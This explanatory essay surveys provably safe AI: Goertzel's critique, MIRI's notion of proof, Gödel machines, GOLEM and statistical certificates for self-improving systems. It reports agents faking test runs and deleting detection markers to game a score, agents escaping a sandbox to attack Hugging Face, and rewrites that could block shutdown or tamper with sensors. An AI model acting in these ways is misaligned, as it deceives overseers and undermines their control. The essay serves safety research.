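# Provably safe AI designs and what a formal guarantee could mean

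## Where the phrase comes from and what a guarantee consists of

Provably safe AI is the idea that a mathematical proof, and not testing alone, should establish that an AI stays within some stated limit of safe behaviour. People have worked on versions of it since the early 2000s, at first mostly for a hypothetical AI that rewrites its own program, and later for trained neural networks, the software around them and AI systems that act on the physical world. They have meant different things by it. Some want a theorem about how an AI will behave in the world, some want the AI to prove things about the changes it makes to itself, and some settle for a ceiling on the probability of harm. Quite a few people have said "provable" when they meant "well understood".

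The phrase "provably non-dangerous AGI" comes from an October 2010 essay by Ben Goertzel on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with the breadth of human thought. Goertzel, who was then building an open-source AI system named OpenCog, criticized what he called the "Scary Idea", that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for a provably non-dangerous one will very probably end the human race. He ascribed this idea to the researchers and followers of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute had helped to fund OpenCog, and Goertzel had for a time held the title of its Director of Research. The institute's own term for a provably non-dangerous design was "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky,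 its main theorist, had coined the term for a very capable AI whose goals are and stay good for humans.

Goertzel had found no careful written argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together from four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. The second is that human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them could drift into something hostile. The third is that an AGI past a certain level would improve itself very fast, which the field calls a hard takeoff. The fourth is that a hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will probably leave no room for humans. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from these premises. He found the first reasonably plausible and saw no good argument for the other three.

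He complained that people who used the word "provably" rarely explained it. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, so he suggested calling an AGI provably non-dangerous if mathematical arguments, together with assumptions that some responsible party believes reasonable, imply that it is safe. He left open who that party might be, and wondered whether it was the overwhelming majority of scientists or the institute itself.

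Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. Theorems about computation concern mathematical computers, and a physical machine behaves like one only to the extent that our physics is right. Physicists sometimes revise their laws, and a proof that relied on the old ones might no longer be relevant. Even if somebody proved that every AGI with a certain architecture achieves goal G, the builders would still have to turn "safety" into a precise G. Goertzel thought human values were too fuzzy and changeable for that, and that our grasp of them was mostly tacit. He also suspected that high intelligence on realistic hardware requires a degree of fundamental unpredictability, and that only designs that need too much computing power to run could be proved safe. He counted his own GOLEM design among those.

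The worry about physics seems the weakest of the three. A revision of fundamental physics seldom changes what a transistor does, and the same worry would apply to any engineering calculation. The worry about G is much harder to dismiss, because nobody can begin a proof until someone has written G down.

### Whose proof, and about what

Readers on LessWrong, the discussion site where many of the institute's supporters wrote, replied that Goertzel had the wrong proof in mind. One of them thought Yudkowsky wanted to put off building an AI until people understood morality and human values well enough. As this reader understood him, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to prove mathematically to itself that a change to its own program preserves its values, and was not asking its designers to prove that the finished AI is harmless. The reader compared this to working out how a whole program operates before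 fixing a bug, instead of patching the line where the bug shows. In the reader's view, Yudkowsky was asking for that sort of understanding, and Goertzel mistook this for a demand for proofs of correctness, which is much stronger.

If Goertzel misread the institute, the mistake was somewhat understandable, because his IEET essay partly answered commenters who had told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounts to killing everyone. Still, Yudkowsky's own writings mostly support the LessWrong readers.

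Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided Friendly AI into three tasks: keeping a well-specified invariant in a goal system that modifies itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a framework for the invariant that does not wipe out the human species. An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that no single step can destroy, so it always holds. Here the property is the target the AI works toward. Yudkowsky thought it was relatively straightforward, in theory, to keep an invariant, but hard to find one that would not be fatal. A utility function, for example, is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as it can on average. An AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a utility function whose best outcome is a solar system covered with tiny smiley faces. A flawless proof could keep the wrong goal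 in place. Yudkowsky's list of ways to wipe out humanity includes self-improvement by deduction, with a reliability of about 100 per cent, by an AI whose programmers did not understand the invariant they had chosen.

Yudkowsky explained what he meant by "provable" most fully in a mailing-list message of September 2005. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, added the message in October 2014 to a 2013 MIRI post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Yudkowsky's model was processor design. No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but a machine can verify the proof when people choose the intermediate lemmas. He hoped that an AI that reasoned at least as well as a human mathematician could prove its changes to itself correct in the same way. He did not claim that the results would be certain,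 because the axioms might be inconsistent and no one can prove otherwise.

Muehlhauser's addition also collects passages from 2008. In October of that year Yudkowsky wrote of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase, and in a comment he used "provably correctly" to modify "self-improves". In December he described programmers with deep insight into intelligence who create a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". The same month, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he wanted a guarantee that survives a billion self-modifications in a row. The guarantee would cover the criterion by which the AI searches for actions, not the external consequences of those actions. Someone who inspects a chess program's code, for example, may be able to prove that it searches for winning positions, but nobody can prove from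 the code that it will beat a particular opponent.

A guarantee of that kind doesn't ensure that an AI's values are good. In the scenario that Yudkowsky considered the default, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that changes itself haphazardly, and its values drift until it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve them. It then keeps whatever values it has at that point.

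Of these passages, only the October 2008 one, which doesn't explain the phrase, fits Goertzel's reading as well as it fits the other. Muehlhauser guessed that Yudkowsky meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in its friendliness, and not proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. He added that MIRI staff tried to avoid "provably Friendly" because so many people took it for a promise of complete safety.

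In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not talking about "provable" alignment or absolute certainty. He would accept a powerful AGI that performs some decisive engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he no longer cared how anyone obtained it. This seems to conflict with the slogan in Muehlhauser's 2013 post that an AI proved correct might work and an AI not proved correct definitely won't. Someone could hold both views by believing that only proof can bring that risk below fifty per cent, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim this in the 2022 passage.

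### Why self-modification made proof attractive

The case for proof is strongest for a self-modifying AI, one that can change its own program or build its successor. If such an AI rewrites itself 10,000 times, each rewrite has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving its goals intact, and errors are independent, then the chance that no rewrite goes wrong is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, which is about 0.005 per cent, or roughly one in 22,000. To keep the total risk across a billion rewrites to one per cent, the risk of each would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Showing this by testing, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, would take around three hundred billion trials of each rewrite with no failures.

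In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that something like proof might matter for Friendly AI because the total probability of catastrophe should not grow by a separate, independent amount with each modification. He said he was not seeking a feeling of absolute safety. Statistical testing adds such a risk every time, which a formal proof can avoid. A proof is a finite chain of steps from stated axioms, and a machine can check each step. If the axioms are true and the checking is correct, the ten-thousandth step is as reliable as the tenth.

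Some risk remains even with proof, but all the proofs share it. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that the axioms are bad or that the checking program has a flaw. The guarantee is then good with probability 99 per cent after one rewrite, and still 99 per cent after 10,000, because every proof relies on the same axioms and the same program.

The calculation depends on the assumption that failures are independent. If the 0.1 per cent came from one blind spot common to all the tests, the risk over 10,000 rewrites would also stay near 0.1 per cent, and proof would have no advantage in this respect. The calculation also leaves out repair. Engineers can tolerate unreliable parts because they can notice a fault and undo it. It is doubtful that they could do the same when the fault is in the goals, since an AI with altered goals has no obvious reason to restore the old ones. Yudkowsky also limited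 his claim to certain types of modification, at certain stages of development, inside a computer chip, which is about as predictable an environment as engineers can make. He did not extend the argument to what an AI does to the world outside.

### The parts of a guarantee

A small program controls two railway signals where two lines meet, and its developers want a guarantee that the signals are never green together. They need a system model, which is a mathematical description of what the proof is about, in this case the colours of the signals and the steps the program can take. They need a specification, which is a precise statement of the property, such as "no reachable state has both signals green". They need a proof and a proof checker, which is a program that accepts or rejects a given proof but does not have to find one. They also need premises, which are whatever the guarantee depends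 on that the proof does not establish, for example that the lamps show the colours the program commands.

The proof can be short. Suppose the program keeps a single token, and a signal can turn green only while it holds the token and must turn red before giving it up. The invariant is that there is one token and any green signal holds it. This is true at the start, when both signals are red, and every step of the program preserves it, so the two signals can never be green at once. The proof covers every sequence of trains for as long as the program runs, without anyone having to examine individual sequences.

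The proof is about variables that stand for signal lamps. Proving that trains do not collide would require a larger system model that includes a world model, which describes how the program's outputs affect the physical and social world. The world model would have to include brakes and drivers who obey signals. Much of the disagreement about provably safe AI is about whether anybody can write such a model for a system that talks to people and acts in an open environment.

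Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, put the general form into symbols. Write Viol(P, x, s) for the statement that program P, run on input x for s steps, has violated the specification. Anyone can settle such a statement by running the program for s steps. That P is safe is then the statement

Safe(P): for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s).

A guarantee that a program is safe covers every possible run, so a single bad run refutes it. Testing good runs can establish the guarantee only if they are known to include every possible run. A proof by invariant can establish it without such a list, because it deals with single states and single steps and then covers all runs by induction on their length. Under mild conditions, the general question of whether an arbitrary program is safe is undecidable, meaning that no single program answers it correctly for every input,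 but people can still prove that a particular program is safe.

According to Kang and Kim, even if a checker has accepted such a proof, four more things must be true before anyone can conclude that the deployed system is safe.

A checker or gate must be sound, meaning that it never accepts anything false or unsafe. For safety, it doesn't also have to be complete, meaning that it never rejects anything true or safe, though an incomplete checker will reject some good programs. A checker can fail to be sound because it is itself a program, and people have found errors in widely used ones.

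The theory in which the proof takes place, meaning its axioms and rules of inference, must be consistent. For statements of the form Safe(P), consistency is enough, and we don't need to assume that everything provable in the theory is true. Suppose the theory proves Safe(P) but Safe(P) is false. Then some input x₀ produces a violation within some number of steps s₀. That run is a finite computation, and any theory with basic arithmetic can prove the result of a finite computation. So the theory also proves that P is unsafe, and it contradicts itself. No consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so consistency remains a premise. It is a fairly reasonable premise, since all proofs in the theory share it and logicians have had about a century to look for contradictions in the standard theories.

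The definitions in the specification must match what people mean by safety. A checker can confirm that P never violates the formula, but it cannot confirm that the formula means "no escape" or "no harm".

Lastly, the deployed system must be unable to do anything that its model cannot do. Kang and Kim take their example from July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but on Kang and Kim's reading it had tested the registry as a channel for fetching packages, while the real registry could also send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved that the environment was secure, but Kang and Kim observe that a proof for the model in people's heads would have been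 valid and the agents would still have escaped.

The soundness of the checker and the consistency of the theory are mathematical claims, and people can get better reason to believe them by using a second checker or a better-studied theory. A derivation can't show that the definitions are adequate or that the model matches the system, because people have to check these by comparing symbols with intentions and with hardware. The match between model and system is also the condition that an adversary attacks directly, on the running system.

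### A true theorem that left attacks open

Cryptographers had faced the same issues long before. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system in which the recipient announces a number n, the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by n. Decrypting it requires taking a square root modulo n, which is easy for someone who knows the primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can take these square roots efficiently without knowing the primes can also factor n efficiently. Nobody knew a fast way to factor large numbers, so people described the system as "provably secure".

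Muehlhauser's MIRI post uses the case to show how much such a label can hide. Rabin's theorem holds only if factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Kang and Kim consider a program whose safety has been proved outright, but many real guarantees depend on an unproved hypothesis within the theorem itself, which should be added to their list.

The definition of an attack was also too narrow. Rabin's proof shows how to turn a device that takes square roots into a device that factors. Suppose n is 77, which is 7 times 11. Someone trying to factor it could pick 10, whose square leaves the remainder 23, and give 23 to the device. Modulo 77, 23 has four square roots: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the device returns 45, subtracting 10 gives 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If it returns 32, the difference is 22 and the common factor is 11. The answers 10 and 67 don't help (67 is the same as −10 modulo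 77), so each attempt succeeds half the time. Soon after Rabin's publication, Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the rival RSA system, pointed out that an adversary who can trick the user into decrypting a text of the adversary's choosing has a much easier task. The theorem was still true, but the attacker could follow the steps of its proof to factor n, using the user's decryptions as the square roots.

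Muehlhauser adds cases in which other conditions failed. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA by exploiting the error messages returned after failed attempts. Other attackers have recovered secrets from the power a chip consumes or the radiation it gives off, neither of which appears in the usual mathematical model. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" signature scheme that Hwang and colleagues broke two years later. Its four-page proof contained an error that the human readers who checked it had missed, so the checking was not sound.

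The proofs still have value. An attacker on Rabin's system who only intercepts messages has to do something as hard as factoring, and no amount of testing could have established that. Muehlhauser concludes that a proof increases confidence, other things being equal, and that any remaining errors lie in the specification or the proof itself. This modest conclusion seems right. He expects the specification to be much harder to get right for friendliness than for encryption, because it involves a good deal of philosophy.

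### Two places for "probably"

A guarantee can be uncertain in two ways, which discussions of safe AI often confuse. First, the theorem may only put a bound on the probability of harm in the model, such as one in a thousand. That probability depends on how likely the model assumes various events to be, and the proof of the bound can be as rigorous as any other. Second, every guarantee is uncertain because the theorem's premises may be false. No proof supplies the probability of that, so whoever relies on the guarantee has to judge it.

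Invented numbers show how the outside part adds up. Suppose a careful engineer gives these chances of failure to the four conditions of Kang and Kim:

| Condition | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| The checker is sound | 0.01 |
| The theory is consistent | 0.001 |
| The definitions are adequate | 0.1 |
| The model matches the deployed system | 0.05 |

The chance that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, 0.161, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.839, whether or not the failures are independent. The probability is exactly 0.839 in the worst case, where no two conditions ever fail together. If the failures were independent, multiplying the chances of success would give about 0.846. The highest possible probability is 0.9, because the definitions alone fail one time in ten.

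If the theorem is probabilistic and bounds the chance of harm at 0.001 when all the conditions hold, the total probability of harm is at most 0.162, which is 0.161 for the chance that a condition fails plus 0.001. Improving the theorem's bound a thousandfold, to one in a million, lowers the total only to 0.161001, while halving the doubt about the definitions lowers it to 0.112. With numbers anything like these, effort spent on a tighter theorem is mostly wasted until the premises are more certain.

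The sum is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate, because a system may still be safe when a premise fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Most unverified software runs safely most of the time. The entries in the sum can also change with circumstances. A model that matches the deployed system well enough in ordinary use may fail quickly once a capable opponent, possibly the AI itself, starts searching for differences between the two.

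### What "provably safe" can mean

The things people have meant by the phrase differ in who does the proving, what the theorem is about, and which premises the guarantee depends on most.

- The AI proves, before it changes its own program, that the change is useful by its own standard, or that its successor will keep its goals. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant. The Gödel machine and the work on tiling agents belong here.
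- A person proves that an idealized agent with certain beliefs about human wishes will let humans switch it off. Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial" AI starts from results of this kind.
- A person proves that a way of choosing actions can do only so much more harm than a source of actions that people already trust. Designs with this property go by the name of quantilizers.
- A person proves a ceiling on the probability of harm, as calculated from the beliefs of an ideal statistical reasoner.
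- A program proves that one particular trained neural network keeps its outputs within limits for every input in a given range.
- An AI about which nobody has proved anything hands over a piece of code or a design together with a proof, and a small checker decides whether to let it through.
- A theorem covers the effects of an AI on the world, as an explicit world model describes them. This is the aim of the programme known as guaranteed safe AI, and the nearest to what Goertzel thought the Singularity Institute was demanding.
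- There is no theorem at all, and "provably" expresses high confidence that comes from understanding a design thoroughly, which is how some of the LessWrong readers took the word in 2010.

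## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving the change useful

The Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), is the best-known design for an AI that proves its own changes useful before making them. The program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides about rewrites, as soon as it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is worth making. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose formulas refer to themselves much as this program does. He wanted an optimal problem solver and was not addressing safety, but over several revisions he worked out in some detail what a machine would need in order to prove anything about its own changes.

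### How the machine works

The machine has one life, which runs in time steps from 1 to T. Its initial software has two parts that share the processor. One part deals with the environment, reading inputs and producing outputs, and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs. The machine's goal is a utility function u, usually the total reward it can expect from the present step to the end of its life:

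u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's complete internal state, Env is its environment's state, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the average over whatever remains uncertain about the environment.

The proof searcher works from axioms stored in the software. Some describe the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes s. Others give the text of the initial program, which is not circular because a program can contain the means to print itself. Others define reward and utility. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The environment axioms limit how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. They can be as weak as the assumption that the world follows some computable probability distribution, or as strong as a complete description of it. The remaining axioms are the standard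 ones of arithmetic and probability.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives each one computing time in proportion to its prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. Only six instructions can act on a proof in progress, and none of them can add an incorrect theorem, so checking a finished proof is trivial. One of the six reads part of the machine's memory and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem, because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output.

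These small programs also write a candidate piece of code named *switchprog*, which would carry out a rewrite. The search is for a proof of the target theorem:

u(state at time t₁ with the switch on) > u(state at time t₁ with the switch off)

If the switch is on, switchprog takes control at t₁; otherwise the current software keeps running and searching for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. When the search finds a proof, a short routine confirms that t₁ has not passed, turns the switch on, waits until t₁, and hands control to switchprog. Switchprog may then overwrite everything except a few items reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

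### Why the machine does not settle for a poor rewrite

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that, in one sense, a Gödel machine does not miss better improvements by taking the first one it can prove. If the axioms are consistent, starting the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later.

The reason is that the value of leaving the switch off already includes every later rewrite that the searcher would find. Schmidhuber's proof consists of little more than this observation. Suppose the machine can expect a total reward of 100 if it never changes, and the searcher has found rewrite A, which would raise this to 110. Suppose also that the unchanged machine would soon find rewrite B, which would give 150, but that waiting for it would lose 5. Leaving the switch off then gives an expected reward of 145. The target theorem for A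 would be that 110 exceeds 145, which is false and so cannot be proved from true axioms. If A also speeds up the proof search, so that the changed machine finds B sooner, A might give 148, and the machine can switch.

The same reasoning covers long chains of rewrites. Since u runs to the end of the machine's life, a proof that the first rewrite is useful already accounts for all the later rewrites it leads to. Schmidhuber gave this answer when asked what prevents later changes from being destructive.

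A rewrite is "globally optimal" only in comparison with what this particular searcher would find and adopt in the time it has. The comparison leaves out a far better rewrite whose usefulness doesn't follow from the axioms, because the unchanged machine would never adopt it either. The first proof may also take a very long time to find. Schmidhuber shows that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable proof-writing program, but the constant is one divided by that program's prior probability. In a language with ten instructions, a program twenty instructions long has a prior of 10⁻²⁰, so the search takes on the order of 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine can replace its searcher with a better one, but only after the slow one has found a proof that it should.

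Some target theorems are easy to prove. The machine must prove only which side of the inequality is larger, and doubling the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead is clearly worthwhile. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine whose initial policy begins with a very long set-up phase, in an environment where pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward. A short proof shows that it should drop the set-up and press the lever. Proofs about changes to a complicated learning system in a messy environment would be much harder to find.

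### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds whatever u rewards. Under Yudkowsky's smiley-face goal, rewrites that help the machine make more smiley faces are provably useful. Utility functions that look harmless have the same problem. Schmidhuber remarks that his standard u takes account of actions that lengthen the machine's life. A rewrite that kept the operators from switching the machine off would therefore count as an improvement, if the axioms allowed a proof that it works. He also describes a machine with a hundred-year life that spends ten years building itself faster hardware from the physical resources around it. Nothing in u would stop it from taking resources that people need.

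The reward axiom about the two input bits has a similar gap, since tampering with the sensor so that the bits always read 11 raises u just as doing the intended task does. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best policy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever, and where the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls these environments uninteresting, but they are harder to dismiss when considering safety, because builders could create one by accident.

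The proof requirement is therefore not an invariant. It applies to the initial software, but a useful rewrite may install a program that changes itself in some other way. The machine may also replace its utility function if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. This will probably be rare, since an agent with a new goal usually does worse at the old one, but the design doesn't protect the original goal for its own sake.

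The environment axioms are premises, and they can be consistent without being true. If they contain a mistaken statement about how a lever works but no contradiction, the machine will find valid proofs that pressing the lever is useful. Consistency was enough for Kang and Kim's Safe(P), but no calculation inside the machine reproduces the behaviour of a real lever, so Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees optimality only in worlds that fit the axioms. A false axiom can also make the theory inconsistent, because the machine enters its observations as theorems. If an observation contradicts a prediction that the axioms imply with certainty, every statement becomes provable, including that any given rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber notes that predictions with a probability below 1 don't necessarily cause such contradictions.

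The machine also ignores every useful rewrite that it can't prove useful. A later theorem shows that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. Schmidhuber seems too quick to dismiss this limit by saying that if no proof exists then "humans cannot do much either". Engineers often adopt improvements without a proof because they did well in tests. A Gödel machine could rely on tests in this way only where its axioms let it prove that a good test result raises expected utility.

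Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Goertzel thought in 2010 that probably nobody ever would.

### GOLEM and steadfast goals

Goertzel proposed his own design, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture), which aims to keep a goal rather than raise utility as fast as possible. He described it on his blog in March 2010, in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* and the posts around it. He called a system "steadfast" if it continues to pursue the same goals over a long period, and he treated building a steadfast system as a separate problem from giving it good goals.

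In GOLEM, the program that controls the system's actions can be replaced. A search program looks for better ones, and a predictor estimates how likely each candidate is to lead to each possible future. A goal evaluator outside the rest of the system scores how well each future fulfils the goal. A fixed program installs the candidate with the best expected score. It can also replace the search program and the predictor, after a fixed tester has checked how well a new predictor would have done on past data. The goal includes keeping this arrangement in place.

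No change in GOLEM requires a proof. Goertzel instead had in mind a proof about the architecture, which a person would write once. He conjectured, but didn't prove, that the system would keep its architecture while pursuing its goal if the goal evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He wrote that he had some proofs about GOLEM in the margins of a book, but that the theorems were "pretty weak".

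The argument depends most on the assumption about the goal evaluator. If the evaluator has to improve as the world changes, another evaluator must judge its improvements, and so on. Abram Demski, in an exchange with Goertzel, suggested letting the searcher learn faster programs that approximate the original evaluator. Goertzel adopted the idea and thought it would not let the system game its own goal. That is doubtful, because a strong search for high-scoring programs will tend to find ones that the approximation scores too high. Goertzel concluded that preserving a formally defined goal is probably not very hard if some parts stay fixed, and that the hard problem is building an evaluator that updates the goal while keeping to its spirit.

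In the IEET essay that October, he claimed that GOLEM was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had made public, but needed too much computing power to be practical.

By 2024 he no longer trusted fixed parts either. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, argued that a system with some immutable parts will often adapt its other parts to get around them, or will persuade or bribe someone to change them. He proposed giving the AI "metagoals", or goals about how its goals may change. The mathematics comes from the contraction mapping theorem. If each round of revision shrinks the distance between any two goal systems by at least a fixed factor c below 1, repeated revision converges to a single fixed point. With c = 0.9 and a first change of size 1, the total drift can't exceed 1 +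 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

When the condition holds everywhere, the system's goals converge to the same fixed point from every starting point, so the builders' original goals have no effect on the final ones, which are determined by the revision process. Goertzel presents his proofs as rough sketches and does not expect the approach to give absolute guarantees.

### Benchmarks in place of proofs

People who build self-improving systems have mostly given up on proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviewed such systems and found that they rely on statistical approximations or external benchmark scores.

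The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues published in 2025, is a prominent example. It starts with a coding agent, a language model plus code that gives it tools and a way of working. The system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model edit that agent's code, runs the new version on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it still works. The archive keeps weaker agents too, because a strong agent may descend from one of them. Its developers reported that the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages.

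The developers also reported that the system gamed an evaluation. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had never run, so the developers set the system to reduce these false claims, which they detected through markers in the agents' logs. One new version scored perfectly by removing the markers. Requiring proof would not have prevented this, because a rewrite that removes the markers is provably useful when the utility function is the detector's score.

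### A statistical certificate

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, tried to recover part of the original guarantee without formal proofs. They first published the design in October 2025 and have since revised it substantially. A new version of the system may replace the current one only if fresh test data give strong enough evidence that its average score is higher. This rule bounds the chance that the system ever adopts a version whose true average is no higher.

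The bound comes from an error budget for the whole run. Let δ be the acceptable total, say 0.05. The first attempt to confirm a change may have an error probability of at most δ/2, the second δ/6, and the k-th δ/(k(k+1)). These limits never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts, so the chance of one or more errors is at most δ, whether or not the attempts are independent.

One form of the certificate works like a gambler's balance. The balance starts at 1, and each paired comparison of the new and old versions multiplies it by 1 + λX, where X is the new version's score minus the old version's and λ is a fraction chosen beforehand. If the new version is no better, the balance's expected value does not grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system adopts the change when the balance reaches 1/α. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt needs a balance of 40 and the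 tenth needs 2,200.

Yudkowsky wanted proof because testing adds a separate risk with every modification. A shrinking budget keeps the total risk bounded without proof, and the number of comparisons needed rises slowly. Detecting a real gain of one percentage point with 95 per cent reliability takes at most about 270,000 comparisons on the first attempt and 1.4 million on the billionth, by a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a related fixed-sample test. Showing that a rewrite goes wrong less than once in a hundred billion times would take three hundred billion failure-free trials. The test needs far fewer because it certifies only an average. A new version that raises the average score but does something disastrous once in ten million runs would pass, and Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound such catastrophic losses.

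They tested the rule on a program that chooses settings for numerical integration. They did 2,000 simulated runs, each with 40 rounds of proposed changes. The table gives the results for the looser of two accuracy requirements.

| Rule for adopting a change | Runs with at least one error | Problems solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight quick comparisons only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
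| A separate 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Error budget for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Careful testing clearly helped, but the budget did no better than ordinary separate tests, which used slightly fewer resources. With the stricter accuracy requirement, even the quick comparisons produced no errors. In a second set of simulations, the budget lowered the share of runs with an error from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect, and it also missed some real improvements.

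They also ran the procedure on a real image classifier, but only for two attempts. The first candidate beat its predecessor by 11.9 percentage points over 25,000 random draws, and the system adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain on fresh draws, so the system kept the first. This test shows that the procedure runs, but it provides little evidence about the error rate over long use. Wu and colleagues no longer count some earlier results, on the CIFAR-10 image set and a simulated lunar landing, as certified improvements, because the published bounds did not support them.

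A lifetime error budget δ can also eventually stop a system from improving. Suppose the evidence in each attempt can favour a change by a factor of at most B over the hypothesis that it is no better. The chance of accepting each change is then at most B times its error allowance, so the expected number of acceptances over the whole run is at most Bδ, which is 50 when B = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. A system can avoid this limit by gathering more evidence for later changes. A Gödel machine doesn't have this limit, because a proof uses none of the error budget.

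The certificate also depends on a protected layer that the system can't alter, which holds the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget. This layer resembles GOLEM's fixed parts, and Goertzel's later doubts about immutable parts apply to it too.

### Low error and correctness everywhere

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, measured how far a low error rate can be from a guarantee for every input. A learner asks a teacher about an unknown rule and must decide when it no longer needs the teacher. When some parts of the rule rarely affected the inputs, a learner using a statistical test that aimed for at most 2 per cent error stopped using the teacher in 91 per cent of trials, and its average error afterwards was only 0.3 per cent. A learner that waited for random inputs to settle the rule completely could stop in fewer than 5 per cent of trials.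 One that knew the rule's structure in advance and chose its questions accordingly always became fully certain after 8 to 16 questions, but that certainty came from the premise about the structure.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, asked when an agent that changes its own learning method can still learn from limited data. They used a standard criterion from learning theory, which requires that a learner with enough examples come close to the best model in its family with high probability, whatever the examples' distribution. They proved that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the family of all models it could reach by changing itself has bounded capacity. A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that a family can label in every possible way.

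In their example, a learner separates points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility. With 100 distinct training points, a polynomial of degree 99 can reproduce any labels, including random ones. If utility is the fit to those points, each increase in degree can raise utility while the learner ends up unable to predict the labels of new points. Wang and colleagues suppose that the agent makes each change only after formally proving that it immediately increases utility. The agent still loses its ability to learn, even though the proofs are correct. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, because his u is expected reward over the rest of the machine's life, but nobody can evaluate that for a real system, and any score computed from limited data can have the same problem.

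Their remedy allows a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by some margin and keeps the new family of models below a capacity limit that depends on the amount of training data. A validation gain alone is not enough, because an agent that keeps choosing among ever larger families can overfit the validation data too. Wu and colleagues need no capacity limit because they freeze each candidate before drawing fresh data for it and claim only that it beats its predecessor, not that it comes close to the best available model. The theorem of Wang and colleagues concerns a worst-case guarantee for data from a fixed distribution, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still do well in practice.

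### When the conditions change

All these guarantees assume that the conditions under which a change passed still hold when the system runs. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments on what happens when they don't. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that decide whether an agent may carry out an action, with the aim of making them more efficient. A typical edit stored a permission and checked it again only when the version number of the user's token changed. This passed every initial test. The experimenters then introduced delegated permissions, which someone further up the chain of delegation could revoke without changing that number. The edited program kept allowing actions after permission had been revoked, while the original program, which checked every time, remained correct.

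A formal proof would have had the same weakness. It would have had to assume that permissions change only when the version number does, and that assumption would have been false after the rules changed, even though the proof was still valid.

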